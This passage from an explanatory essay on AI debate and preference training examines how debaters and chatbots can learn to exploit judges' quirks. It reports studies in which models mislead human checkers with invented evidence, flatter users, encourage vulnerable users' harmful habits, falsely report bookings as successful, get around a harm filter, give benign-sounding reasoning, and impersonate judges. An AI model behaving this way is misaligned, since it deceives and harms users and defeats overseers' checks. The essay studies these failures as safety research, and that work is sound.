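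The largest group prefers careful argument, but quotation wins overall because it does tolerably well with everyone, while careful argument does poorly with type Z. If type Z made up less than about 13% of the panel, with X and Y in the same proportion to each other, careful argument would win. What the debater learns therefore depends on whom the designers happened to recruit, as well as on how each person judges.

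More verdicts would not correct this. The gap between quotation and careful argument is less than three points, so a small experiment could easily miss it. With about 2,400 debates in each style, the gap would typically just exceed its margin of error, so a larger training run would make the debater more likely to settle on quotation. Extra verdicts bring the debater closer to the panel's average here, whereas in the earlier case of random errors they brought it closer to the intended standard.

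These win rates assume fixed opponents. In self-play, the opponents change as the debater learns, so the result can differ from training on a reward model. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train a model against versions of itself, using people's pairwise choices without first turning them into scores. The goal is an equilibrium, a way of responding that no alternative beats on average. If one response beats each of the others by a majority, the equilibrium is to always give that response.

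If the explanation, email and sympathy were styles of debating, the equilibrium would be the explanation. The email would win more often than the explanation while more than 20% of opponents offered sympathy, and less often once sympathy became rarer than that. The same judges would therefore teach the email through a reward model fitted to an even mix of the three, but the explanation through self-play. The win rates above don't show how quotation does directly against careful argument, so they don't settle whether quotation would survive self-play.

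Some panels, like the three labellers who read "helpful" differently, have no majority favourite. If the three responses beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, the equilibrium gives each one a third of the time. This mixture preserves the disagreement better than a single winner does, but training might keep cycling through the responses instead of settling on it.

### Verdicts from different months

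Pooling verdicts from different dates creates the same problem within a single panel. Suppose judges accept unsourced claims 70% of the time in the first month, 50% in the second and 30% in the third. A debater trained on equal numbers of verdicts from each month learns an acceptance rate of 50%, although the current rate is 30%.

The error can change what the debater does. Suppose adding a source uses up words the debater needs elsewhere, so that sourced claims succeed 40% of the time every month. Unsourced claims succeed 50% of the time in the pooled data but only 30% of the time with the present judges. A debater trained on the pooled data would therefore learn to leave the source out, even though including it would now succeed more often.

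When a panel's standard is drifting, pooling more months of verdicts narrows the margin of error but can move the estimate further from the current standard. With 100 verdicts a month, the third month alone gives an estimate of 30%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. All three months together give 50%, with a margin of about 6 points, which is 20 points away from the current standard. If the standard moves steadily, an average over n months with equal numbers of verdicts describes the panel as it was (n − 1)/2 months before the latest one, or five and a half months before it for a year of data.

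A debater that receives live verdicts has an advantage when judges' standards drift, because the current judges determine its reward. A reward model trained on old verdicts keeps applying the old standard until someone retrains it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a person's preference between two actions switches once, at an unknown time, a system that never uses feedback on its actions makes errors in proportion to the length of the task. In the proof's example, even the best fixed plan is wrong about a quarter of the time on average. A system that updates after its first error makes only about one mistake per switch. But the proof assumes that one piece of feedback reveals the right action, and one verdict from an inconsistent judge doesn't.

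Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for such changes in people's moral choices. The 404 participants they analysed each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, choosing which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that recurred throughout. Participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

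The researchers then trained a model on each person's choices in one session and tested it on later sessions. For the 153 people whose answers and apparent standards were both unstable, the error rate clearly grew in three of the four tests as the number of comparisons since training increased. As with retests after longer gaps, the increase suggests drift, though growing carelessness would have the same effect.

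In every group of participants, a model trained on everyone's choices together predicted individuals' choices worse than their personal models did. This is consistent with pooling hiding real differences between people. But some of the gap may come from the type of model, because the pooled model was a fine-tuned GPT-2 while the personal models were small neural networks built for the task.

Data from deployed systems are harder to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving conversational models in production, reports that reward models predicted preferences in later batches of data with only about 50% to 60% accuracy; random guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on a batch rose once the reward model had trained on it. Drifting standards could explain this, but so could changes in the conversations or in the models that produced the responses.

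Even when drift is certain, the latest standard isn't always the best one. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer patient features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or just been tired. Judges who stop accepting unsourced claims may have learned that such claims are often false, in which case the debater should follow the 30%. If the judges have only become impatient, their earlier verdicts may be better. In both cases, the designers would want one month's standard, but the pooled data average to 50%, which matches neither the first month nor the last.

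### When an average is a fair compromise

A defender of pooling could reply that a standard that no single judge holds may still be a fair compromise. Every judge ranks the draft email first or second, for example, while 40% rank the explanation last. Halpern and colleagues observe that the Borda count tends to favour responses that no group strongly objects to. That is a reasonable goal for designers who need one assistant to serve everyone. The usual objection is that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

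This defence works best when the judges disagree about values and fails when they disagree about facts. If some judges think that 6 + 9 is 15 and others think it is 16, a debater gains nothing by finding an answer acceptable to both groups. The panel also has to represent the people whose values should count, in suitable proportions. If one type of judge makes up 25% of a panel because of how a contractor recruited the judges, that type has no special claim to decide the outcome.

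Votes also don't measure how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training on users' preferences makes the assistant mention the grant less. If the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of users who need it and minus one point to each of the other 80%, the average benefit is 1.2 points per user, but four out of five users would vote against it.

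Comparisons alone can't always reveal how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose half the users prefer response b to response a by 3 points, and the other half prefer a by 1 point. Response b is then better on average. If the point values are reversed, a is better. The votes split evenly in both cases, so Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that no method can always recover the average benefit from the votes, no matter how many there are.

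Inconsistency can help here. If people waver more when they care less, how often they contradict themselves is evidence of how strong their preferences are. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues for labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The more reliably these labellers choose the response they prefer, the larger the worst-case loss in average satisfaction, because reliable votes reveal only the direction of a preference. Under suitable conditions, collecting at least two comparisons from each labeller, and recording which ones came from the same person, can recover more of the missing information.

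The designers wanted careful argument because they hoped it would lead judges to the truth. By that standard, the panel's preference for heavy quotation is a quirk, however evenly the judges share it. Heavy quotation would be a fair compromise if the designers had instead wanted to please a panel with varied tastes, since types X and Y rank it second and type Z ranks it first.

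## When a debater can learn the quirks of particular judges

Heavy quotation won in the three-type example because the debater had to use one style with every judge. A debater that can recognise a judge's type can switch to the style that type prefers.

| Judge type | Share of panel | Win rate with quotation for everyone | Win rate with the type's favourite style |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 0.60 | 0.70 (careful argument) |
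| Y | 35% | 0.60 | 0.80 (confident argument) |
| Z | 25% | 0.70 | 0.70 (heavy quotation) |
| Whole panel | 100% | 0.625 | 0.735 |

Recognising the judge raises the debater's win rate from 62.5% to 73.5%. With some judges, it also brings the debater closer to the careful argument its designers wanted. The debater never argued carefully before, and now it does so in every debate judged by type X. But designers who test it only on type X judges may wrongly conclude that it argues carefully with everyone.

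A debater can exploit a *shared quirk* without knowing who is judging, because nearly every judge has it. A *judge-specific quirk* belongs to one judge or one group, like type Y's weakness for confident argument. Exploiting it is worthwhile only if the debater can tell when it is facing such a judge, since arguing confidently to every judge wins just 59% of debates.

Some quirks fall between the shared and the individual. Most people like to hear that they are right, but a debater can't exploit this without some idea of what the judge believes. The debater doesn't need to know who the judge is, because a single question from the judge may reveal the belief.

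### Quirks that most judges share

Model judges share several known quirks. Khan and colleagues found that theirs favoured longer arguments, even when those were weaker, and that some verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. The judges also sometimes accepted quotes that the software had marked as unverified, despite an instruction not to. Researchers can often work around a shared quirk once they know about it. Khan and colleagues enforced word limits and had model judges rule on each debate twice, once with the answers in each order. Their human judges showed little sign of being swayed by answer order in debates, so people don't necessarily share the quirks that model judges have in common.

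Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary preference training can exploit quirks that people share. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to check answers the models gave before and after training. In the first task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for it. With the story in front of them, 35 people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked.

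For the story questions, the researchers trained two reward models, one on human judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected and the other on general preference labels from a public website. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests available.

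| Task and reward | Wrong human verdicts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model from Khan and colleagues' data | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, reward model from general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the first reward model, people did worse than chance. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

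No model in this study had information about who would check its work, and the researchers recruited the checkers separately from the people whose judgements had trained the reward models. The quirks must therefore have been common enough to carry over to new people. This is clearest in the programming results, where the two-test rule, which contains no information about any individual, had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, only slightly lower than the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

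It is less clear how often normal training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that training had cut the stories off after about 480 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), though the average story has about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to make its answers sound right but can't learn to answer correctly.

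Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the missing text doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

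Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many training pipelines cut off long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long source. The second point is somewhat persuasive for debate, because the judge often can't read the story either. But debaters normally can, so they can win by being right, an option Wen and colleagues' model mostly lacked. The study is good evidence that people share exploitable quirks, but weaker evidence that a well-informed debater would rely on them.

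### The GPT-4o update

Another example is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

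The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that thumbs data can favour agreeable answers. This early assessment doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI did not report testing each change separately for its effect on sycophancy.

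The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' reaction. Such a trial is poorly suited to finding a shared quirk, because if people reward agreement during training, similar people will probably reward it in the trial too.

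Users often reveal their opinions in what they write, so the model could exploit this quirk without recognising anyone. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about a user between conversations, made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. With memory, a model can go beyond a quirk that users share and repeat the particular kinds of agreement that one user has liked.

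### What exploiting one judge requires

A shared quirk affects nearly every verdict, so training will find it sooner or later unless something else wins more often. The argument that a debater will learn the quirks of particular judges needs more premises:

- The judge has a quirk that many other judges lack.
- The quirk lasts long enough for the debater to learn it.
- The debater receives some cue to who is judging.
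- During training, the debater tries the behaviour that exploits the quirk.
- Nothing penalises that behaviour enough to outweigh the gain.

If any of these is false, the argument fails.

### Whether judges differ in what persuades them

The judges in earlier sections differed in accuracy, severity and how they interpreted words such as "helpful", but a debater can exploit these differences only if they affect which arguments win. Some evidence on this comes from Khan and colleagues, who made their debaters more persuasive without training them. A debater wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument, and another model, the *preference model*, picked the draft it rated most likely to persuade a judge.

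In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates and also served as the preference model, picking each debater's arguments from several drafts. Choosing from more drafts made the judge more accurate, because it helped the debater with the correct answer more than the opponent. Khan and colleagues then had a different model, GPT-4-Base, pick the drafts while GPT-4-Turbo went on judging. The judge became less accurate, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the strength of the debaters. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the models' different preferences, since the draft that best persuades one model may not best persuade the other.

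This suggests that persuasiveness depends partly on the judge, but GPT-4-Base strongly favoured whichever answer came first, so it may just have been bad at picking drafts. The researchers also assumed, without measuring again, that each debater was as strong as it had been when GPT-4-Turbo picked its drafts.

The result also doesn't show a debater exploiting a quirk. Both sides were copies of the same debater, so the researchers measured how often the judge was right, not how often a debater won. Adapting to the judge improved its accuracy. If the debaters had been exploiting GPT-4-Turbo's weaknesses to argue for wrong answers, the matched preference model should have made its verdicts less accurate.

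Much of the persuasiveness also carried over to other judges. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had not picked the drafts, but they too judged more accurately when the debaters were stronger. This would not have happened if the debaters had learned only GPT-4-Turbo's preferences.

People and models seem to differ more. Khan and colleagues calculated debaters' ratings from model judges' verdicts. A debater based on Claude 2.1 was rated 139 points above one based on GPT-3.5, which corresponds to winning about 69% of debates between them. The GPT-4-Turbo debater led the Claude debater by only 62 points, or about 59% of debates. If people had the same tastes as the model judges, their verdicts should have differed most between the Claude and GPT-3.5 debaters. Instead, people judged debates with these two about equally well, and did clearly worse with both than with GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues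 conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them, though accuracy is again only an indirect measure of persuasion.

There is less evidence about differences between individual people. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, nine said that longer debate arguments were easier to judge and six said that length made no difference. An argument that is easier to judge isn't necessarily more persuasive, so this is only weak evidence that a debater might gain by adjusting the length of its arguments to each judge.

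### How long a quirk has to last

Even a large quirk takes many verdicts to learn. A type Y judge votes for confident argument 80% of the time and for heavy quotation 60% of the time. Someone testing both styles on this judge would need about 40 debates with each before the gap typically exceeded its margin of error. With a type X judge, who prefers careful argument to quotation by only 10 points, they would need about 170 with each. These are minimums, because training doesn't compare two styles this neatly.

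Few people judge enough debates for a debater to learn their smaller quirks. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements from 30 people, or a little over 200 each. That might be enough to learn one judge's 20-point quirk but not a 10-point one. A group's quirk is easier to learn than an individual's. If 35% of judges are type Y and share some recognisable feature, a training run of 10,000 debates contains about 3,500 verdicts from them, even if no single judge gives more than a few.

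Inconsistency in a judge's verdicts gives some protection, but random errors only slow the debater's learning. If a type Y judge also gave the opposite verdict by mistake in 20% of debates, the debater would need about 120 debates in each style instead of 40.

Drift can protect a judge completely, but only if the quirk changes faster than the debater can learn it. Suppose a judge favors confident argument over quotation, but the gap in win rates shrinks by 5 points a month and closes after four months. A judge who decides 20 debates a month will have given only 80 verdicts by then, with an average gap of 10 points, so the debater can't learn the quirk before it disappears. If the same judge decides 200 debates a month, the debater could learn the quirk in about two weeks and exploit it for more than three months.

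A debater that stops training can also keep using a tactic after the quirk it exploited has disappeared. If the win rate for confident argument falls to 50% with this judge, a debater that still argues that way will do 10 points worse than one that quotes heavily. It no longer exploits the judge, but it hasn't moved any closer to careful argument.

Debaters might also cause drift. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a system has more opportunity to manipulate people when training rewards it for results over a long period. A recommender system can't make someone addicted with one video, for example, but it might with many. Similarly, a debater would have a reason to change a judge's taste if its reward depended on a series of debates before the same judge, but not if training rewarded each debate separately.

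### An experiment with a vulnerable minority

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model can learn to treat exploitable people differently from everyone else. The model was a chatbot and the judges were simulated users, played by another language model. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talked to a batch of simulated users.
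2. The model playing the users rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely. It can learn from single replies marked good or bad, whereas ordinary preference training needs pairs.

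They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training.

In the first experiments, every user rewarded some kind of bad behaviour. Users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement for habits such as gambling or drug use, and the chatbot learned to provide it. Users disliked hearing that a trip or restaurant booking had failed, so the chatbot learned to say it had succeeded. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky actions and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar ones.

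Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so they repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Vulnerable users rated encouragement highly, and the others rated sound advice highly. The chatbot saw a profile of each user, with details such as age, job and personal history. Vulnerable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and the others' profiles implied that they made their own decisions.

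Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, it encouraged one user's harmful habits but gave proper advice to another user whose profile differed almost only in character traits.

Such a small group can matter perhaps partly because of how the training picks its examples. The thumbs-up set contains only 6.25% of conversations. If the researchers drew it from all users together and vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, a group of 2% could supply up to about a third of it. In a debate where each verdict counts equally, 2% of judges would have much less influence on how the debater argues in general. But if the debater can tell who those judges are, they could still determine how it argues in front of them.

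Selective behaviour is hard to notice. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as it had before training.

The experiment tests only some of the premises. The researchers wrote the quirk into fixed instructions for the model that played the users, so the study assumes that the quirk exists and lasts. The profiles also provided a clear cue. The study tests whether training will connect that cue with the exploiting behaviour. Training did connect them, even though the chatbot's earlier safety training discouraged that behaviour.

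The users were simulated, partly because the experiment could have harmed real ones. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would reward harmful replies. That is plausible, but a simulation can't show how large this fraction is or how consistently real people would reward such replies. The chatbot also had no opponent, and each user was judging advice about their own life. This may make people easier to flatter than a judge deciding a question about a story.

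### What a judge's questions give away

A profile that describes someone as gullible makes the task easy, so Williams and colleagues ran further experiments with weaker cues, in which half the users were vulnerable.

| What the chatbot could go by | Result |
|---|---|
| A profile that mentioned red objects for vulnerable users and blue ones for others | Learned faster than with the original profiles |
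| No profile, but a first message that hinted at the type | Learned faster than with the original profiles |
| No profile, and a first message that gave little away | Struggled after one message but succeeded after two |
| Identical profiles and first messages | Harmful in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with others |

The colour result shows that a cue can be unrelated to the quirk. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed training by making the chatbot more careful. If the same specialists always judge the medical debates, a debater could use the topic as its cue.

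In the last experiment, the chatbot could identify the user only from what they said in the conversation. If we count harmful behaviour as a guess that the user was vulnerable, it guessed right about 78% of the time. With equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, about 79% of its harmful conversations were with vulnerable users. If only 2% of users had been vulnerable, the same guesses would have been wrong in 93% of the harmful conversations. A chatbot rewarded for pleasing everyone would then need much stronger evidence before acting on a guess. Similarly, a debater needs a stronger cue to exploit a rare kind of judge than a common one.

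Whether a debater gets cues about its judge depends on the format. If the judge asks no questions, the debater sees only the question under debate, its assigned answer and the arguments so far, none of which identifies the judge. Williams and colleagues note that the paid labellers in ordinary preference training are similarly anonymous, so a model can only learn tricks that work on average. The exception they mention is when labellers talk to the model themselves.

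A debater can also learn a judge's quirks during an interactive debate. In Khan and colleagues' version, the judge could make a statement after each round, and both debaters saw it for the rest of the debate. There were three rounds, so the debaters could respond to two of these statements. A judge who asks "Where does the story say that?" probably cares about quotes, and one who asks "How sure are you?" may be open to a show of confidence. Questions can also reveal which answer the judge is leaning towards.

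A debater can gain from such cues even if they are unreliable. In the three-type example, suppose the judge's questions correctly reveal the type in half the debates. In the other half, they suggest a type at random, with the same frequencies as on the panel, and the debater can't tell which debates are which. Its best policy is still to use the favourite style of whichever type the questions suggest. It then wins 66.8% of debates, which gives it about 40% of the gain from perfect recognition. If the questions were informative in fewer than about 15% of debates, the debater would do best to ignore them and quote heavily every time.

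Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask the debaters questions. This suggests that, in debates about a story, designers could remove this cue with little loss of accuracy. It doesn't show that letting judges ask questions is safe, because nobody had trained the debaters to take advantage of them.

Removing cues is harder in a product that is supposed to adapt to its users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawn update, concedes that with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, "a single default can't capture every preference." Letting a model adapt to each person would avoid relying on an average preference that nobody holds, but the model would need the same information to exploit them. Williams and colleagues similarly compare personalisation to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when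 a model receives a particular signal.

### Finding the exploit and avoiding a penalty

A debater can have an incentive to exploit a quirk and still never do so. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons, including too little data, too little training and a model that isn't capable enough. Training can also settle on a strategy that is better than its close alternatives but not the best overall. A debater that quotes heavily and wins 62.5% of the time could get stuck this way. Confident argument would do better with type Y judges, but a debater that has almost stopped using other styles may never try it with them often enough to learn this.

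Language models already vary in how confident they sound and how much they quote, so training will often come across a quirk of style by chance. An elaborate deception is less likely to appear this way. But Williams and colleagues' chatbot relied on random variation in its own replies and still found behaviours that its safety training had made rare. They suspect that small changes to harmless replies were enough to steer training towards those behaviours.

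A penalty could then remove the gain. In debate, the penalty might come from an opponent who exposes the trick, but Williams and colleagues had to look elsewhere. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot remained nearly as harmful, although it did better on the standard tests.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it flagged as harmful before the chatbot was trained on them. This often helped. In the booking experiment, it stopped the chatbot from lying that a booking had succeeded. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and the filter often missed this. A debater that switches between careful, confident and quotation-heavy argument would be even harder to catch, because each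 debate looks acceptable on its own and the pattern shows only when someone compares debates before different judges.

Reading the model's reasoning may not solve this. Williams and colleagues asked a chatbot trained with 10% vulnerable users to write out its reasons before replying. It almost always justified encouraging harmful habits as good for the user, and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. A debater could similarly write that it is being clear and direct to help the judge, when training has taught it to sound confident because this judge votes for confident debaters.

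## Whether an opposing debater corrects for a judge's quirks

A debater always has an opponent, unlike the chatbot that learned to encourage vulnerable users' harmful habits. This is the main reason to hope that debate resists quirks better than preference labelling does. Suppose Bob notices that a judge trusts confident speakers, so he argues a weak case with great confidence. Alice, his opponent, can expose the tactic by pointing out that Bob has offered no evidence. She can also sound just as confident, so that the judge's weakness no longer favours either side. If opponents reliably do one or the other, quirks should cancel out and the better case should win.

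### A simple model of cancellation

The Bradley-Terry formula can express this argument. It is easiest to state in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and log-odds of 1 mean 73%. Suppose Alice defends the true answer and Bob a false one, and that

log-odds that Alice wins = merit lead + Alice's style effect − Bob's style effect

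The merit lead is how much better Alice's case is by the intended standard. The style effect is what a debater gains by exploiting the judge's quirk. If Alice's merit lead is 1 and a confident tone is worth 1.5, there are four possible results:

| Who sounds confident | Log-odds for Alice | Alice wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 73% |
| Both | 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1 | 73% |
| Only Bob | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 38% |
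| Only Alice | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 92% |

If both debaters can use the style the judge favours, the outcome depends on the merits of their cases, but if only Bob can, he wins most debates despite having the worse case. Alice can reduce the tactic's effect by exposing it. She becomes the favourite if her objection removes more than a third of the value of Bob's confident tone, and she wins 56% of the time if it removes half.

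In the model, a debater wins more often by sounding confident whatever the opponent does, so training teaches both sides to do it. The verdicts then follow merit, but both debaters have still learned to exploit the judge's quirk. Confident claims may also use up words that Alice needs for evidence. If her merit lead falls to 0.4 as a result, she wins only 60% of debates, even though the two style effects cancel.

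A quirk also doesn't cancel out when only one debater can use it. If the judge already believes Bob's answer, only Bob can appeal to that belief. A debater who speaks second can adapt to what the first one said. If the true answer needs qualifications, Alice can't match Bob's certainty without overstating her case.

The effects of judge-specific quirks can also cancel out if both debaters can tell what kind of judge they have. In self-play they are equally good at this, and in an interactive debate both see the judge's questions. Both learn to sound confident in front of a type Y judge, but neither gains an advantage from that judge's bias toward confidence.

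### Strong judges, weak judges and a possible threshold

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow arguments they could not have thought of, and will set aside a bias once a debater points it out. Honest debaters win before such a judge, so training makes them better at supplying the reasoning the judge lacks. If the judge is weak, and accepts misleading evidence but rejects the explanation of what is wrong with it, training makes debaters better at misleading.

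If this picture is right, debate should work with judges above some threshold of ability and fail with judges below it. Irving and Askell call the threshold "only intuition". They note that the region between success and failure could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. The simple model supports the second possibility, because in that model debate fails when the uncancelled style effect exceeds the merit lead that the judge can perceive, and both depend on the question as well as the judge.

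A debater must also know about a judge's error to expose it. In an informal trial, Irving and Askell had two debaters argue about whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. A layperson who was present believed the lying debater because they misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. But a judge's questions can also show debaters which quirks to exploit, and removing the questions to prevent this makes honest correction harder.

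Irving and Askell add that experiments need skilled debaters. If researchers pick debaters at random, honesty may appear to be the winning strategy even if practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. The most useful evidence therefore comes from debaters selected or trained to win.

### Debaters optimised to persuade

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The debaters were built from four language models and differed in how much their drafts were selected and revised. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

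When Khan and colleagues made lone advisers more persuasive, the judge instead became less accurate, because the advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than correct ones. The researchers suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room to improve on wrong ones. The contrast with debate is good evidence that an opponent changes how persuasiveness affects a judge's accuracy.

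The study is weaker evidence that an opposing debater corrects for a judge's quirks, because the set-up favoured the truth in other ways. The debaters could show the judge verified quotes from the story, which help the correct side more. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotes and rose well above its usual level when they allowed only quotes. The models also often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, although the researchers reduced this by choosing plausible wrong answers. Strict word limits controlled for the judge's preference for long arguments, so the opponent did not have to correct for it.

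Longer debates did not help the model judges either. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as Khan and colleagues added rounds, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate after two rounds. More rounds give an opponent more chances to expose a trick, but also give the debater defending the wrong answer more chances to mislead the judge. The difference between the judges fits the idea that debate helps strong judges and harms weak ones.

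All these results come from model judges. The main test with people used debaters and advisers optimised to only one level. People were more accurate in debates than in consultancies, which shows that an opponent helps them, but the test couldn't show whether a more persuasive opponent helps more. People also judged debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo more accurately than debates between weaker models, but those models differed in more than persuasiveness.

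Selecting good drafts also differs from training, which can teach a debater new tactics. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did train their debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and the model judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Learning to win therefore helped the judge reach the right answer on balance, though the debaters again had a text to draw on.

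### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested the effect of an opponent more directly by training the same model with and without a critic. Without a critic, the solver's answers to mathematics problems went straight to the judge, a weaker model. The solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, it was inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

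With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks. The judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Model judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Model judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on a judge's verdicts and training on known answers. The absolute gain is only 2 points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not fall afterwards, because designers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Part of this stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training would delay the discovery of tricks as well as the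 learning of mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues report that the critic developed tricks of its own, such as using bold type and capitals and demanding that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They point out that the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before replying, whereas the solver must prepare for any criticism. Because the judge preferred long replies, the solver's accuracy also collapsed when the critic's replies had no length limit.

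Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse, so the designers' rule controlled this quirk when the opponent had not. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

In a further experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to invent quotes and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. When the solver could write a rebuttal, it used bold type, capitals and accusations too. But the judge focused more on the mathematics, and its verdicts were more reliable than without the rebuttal.

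Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing cancellation by copying. Both sides shouted, and the judge looked for something else to decide the case. But the rebuttal also let the solver expose the critic's bluffs, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations for the better verdicts. The experiment also illustrates the limit in the simple model, since both sides learned to shout even though the verdicts improved. Kenton and colleagues avoid some of this problem by keeping only the solver's first answer, which contained no shouting.

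In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model judge, with less encouraging results. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the model had nearly mastered the study's easier problems before training, so it had less left to learn about solving or criticising them. Whether a critic protects the judge may therefore depend on how much the debaters can still gain by improving their arguments.

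### People who start with a false belief

A judge's existing belief is a hard test for cancellation because only one side can appeal to it. Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about a little-known development in science or technology. For example, participants chose whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for instance that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

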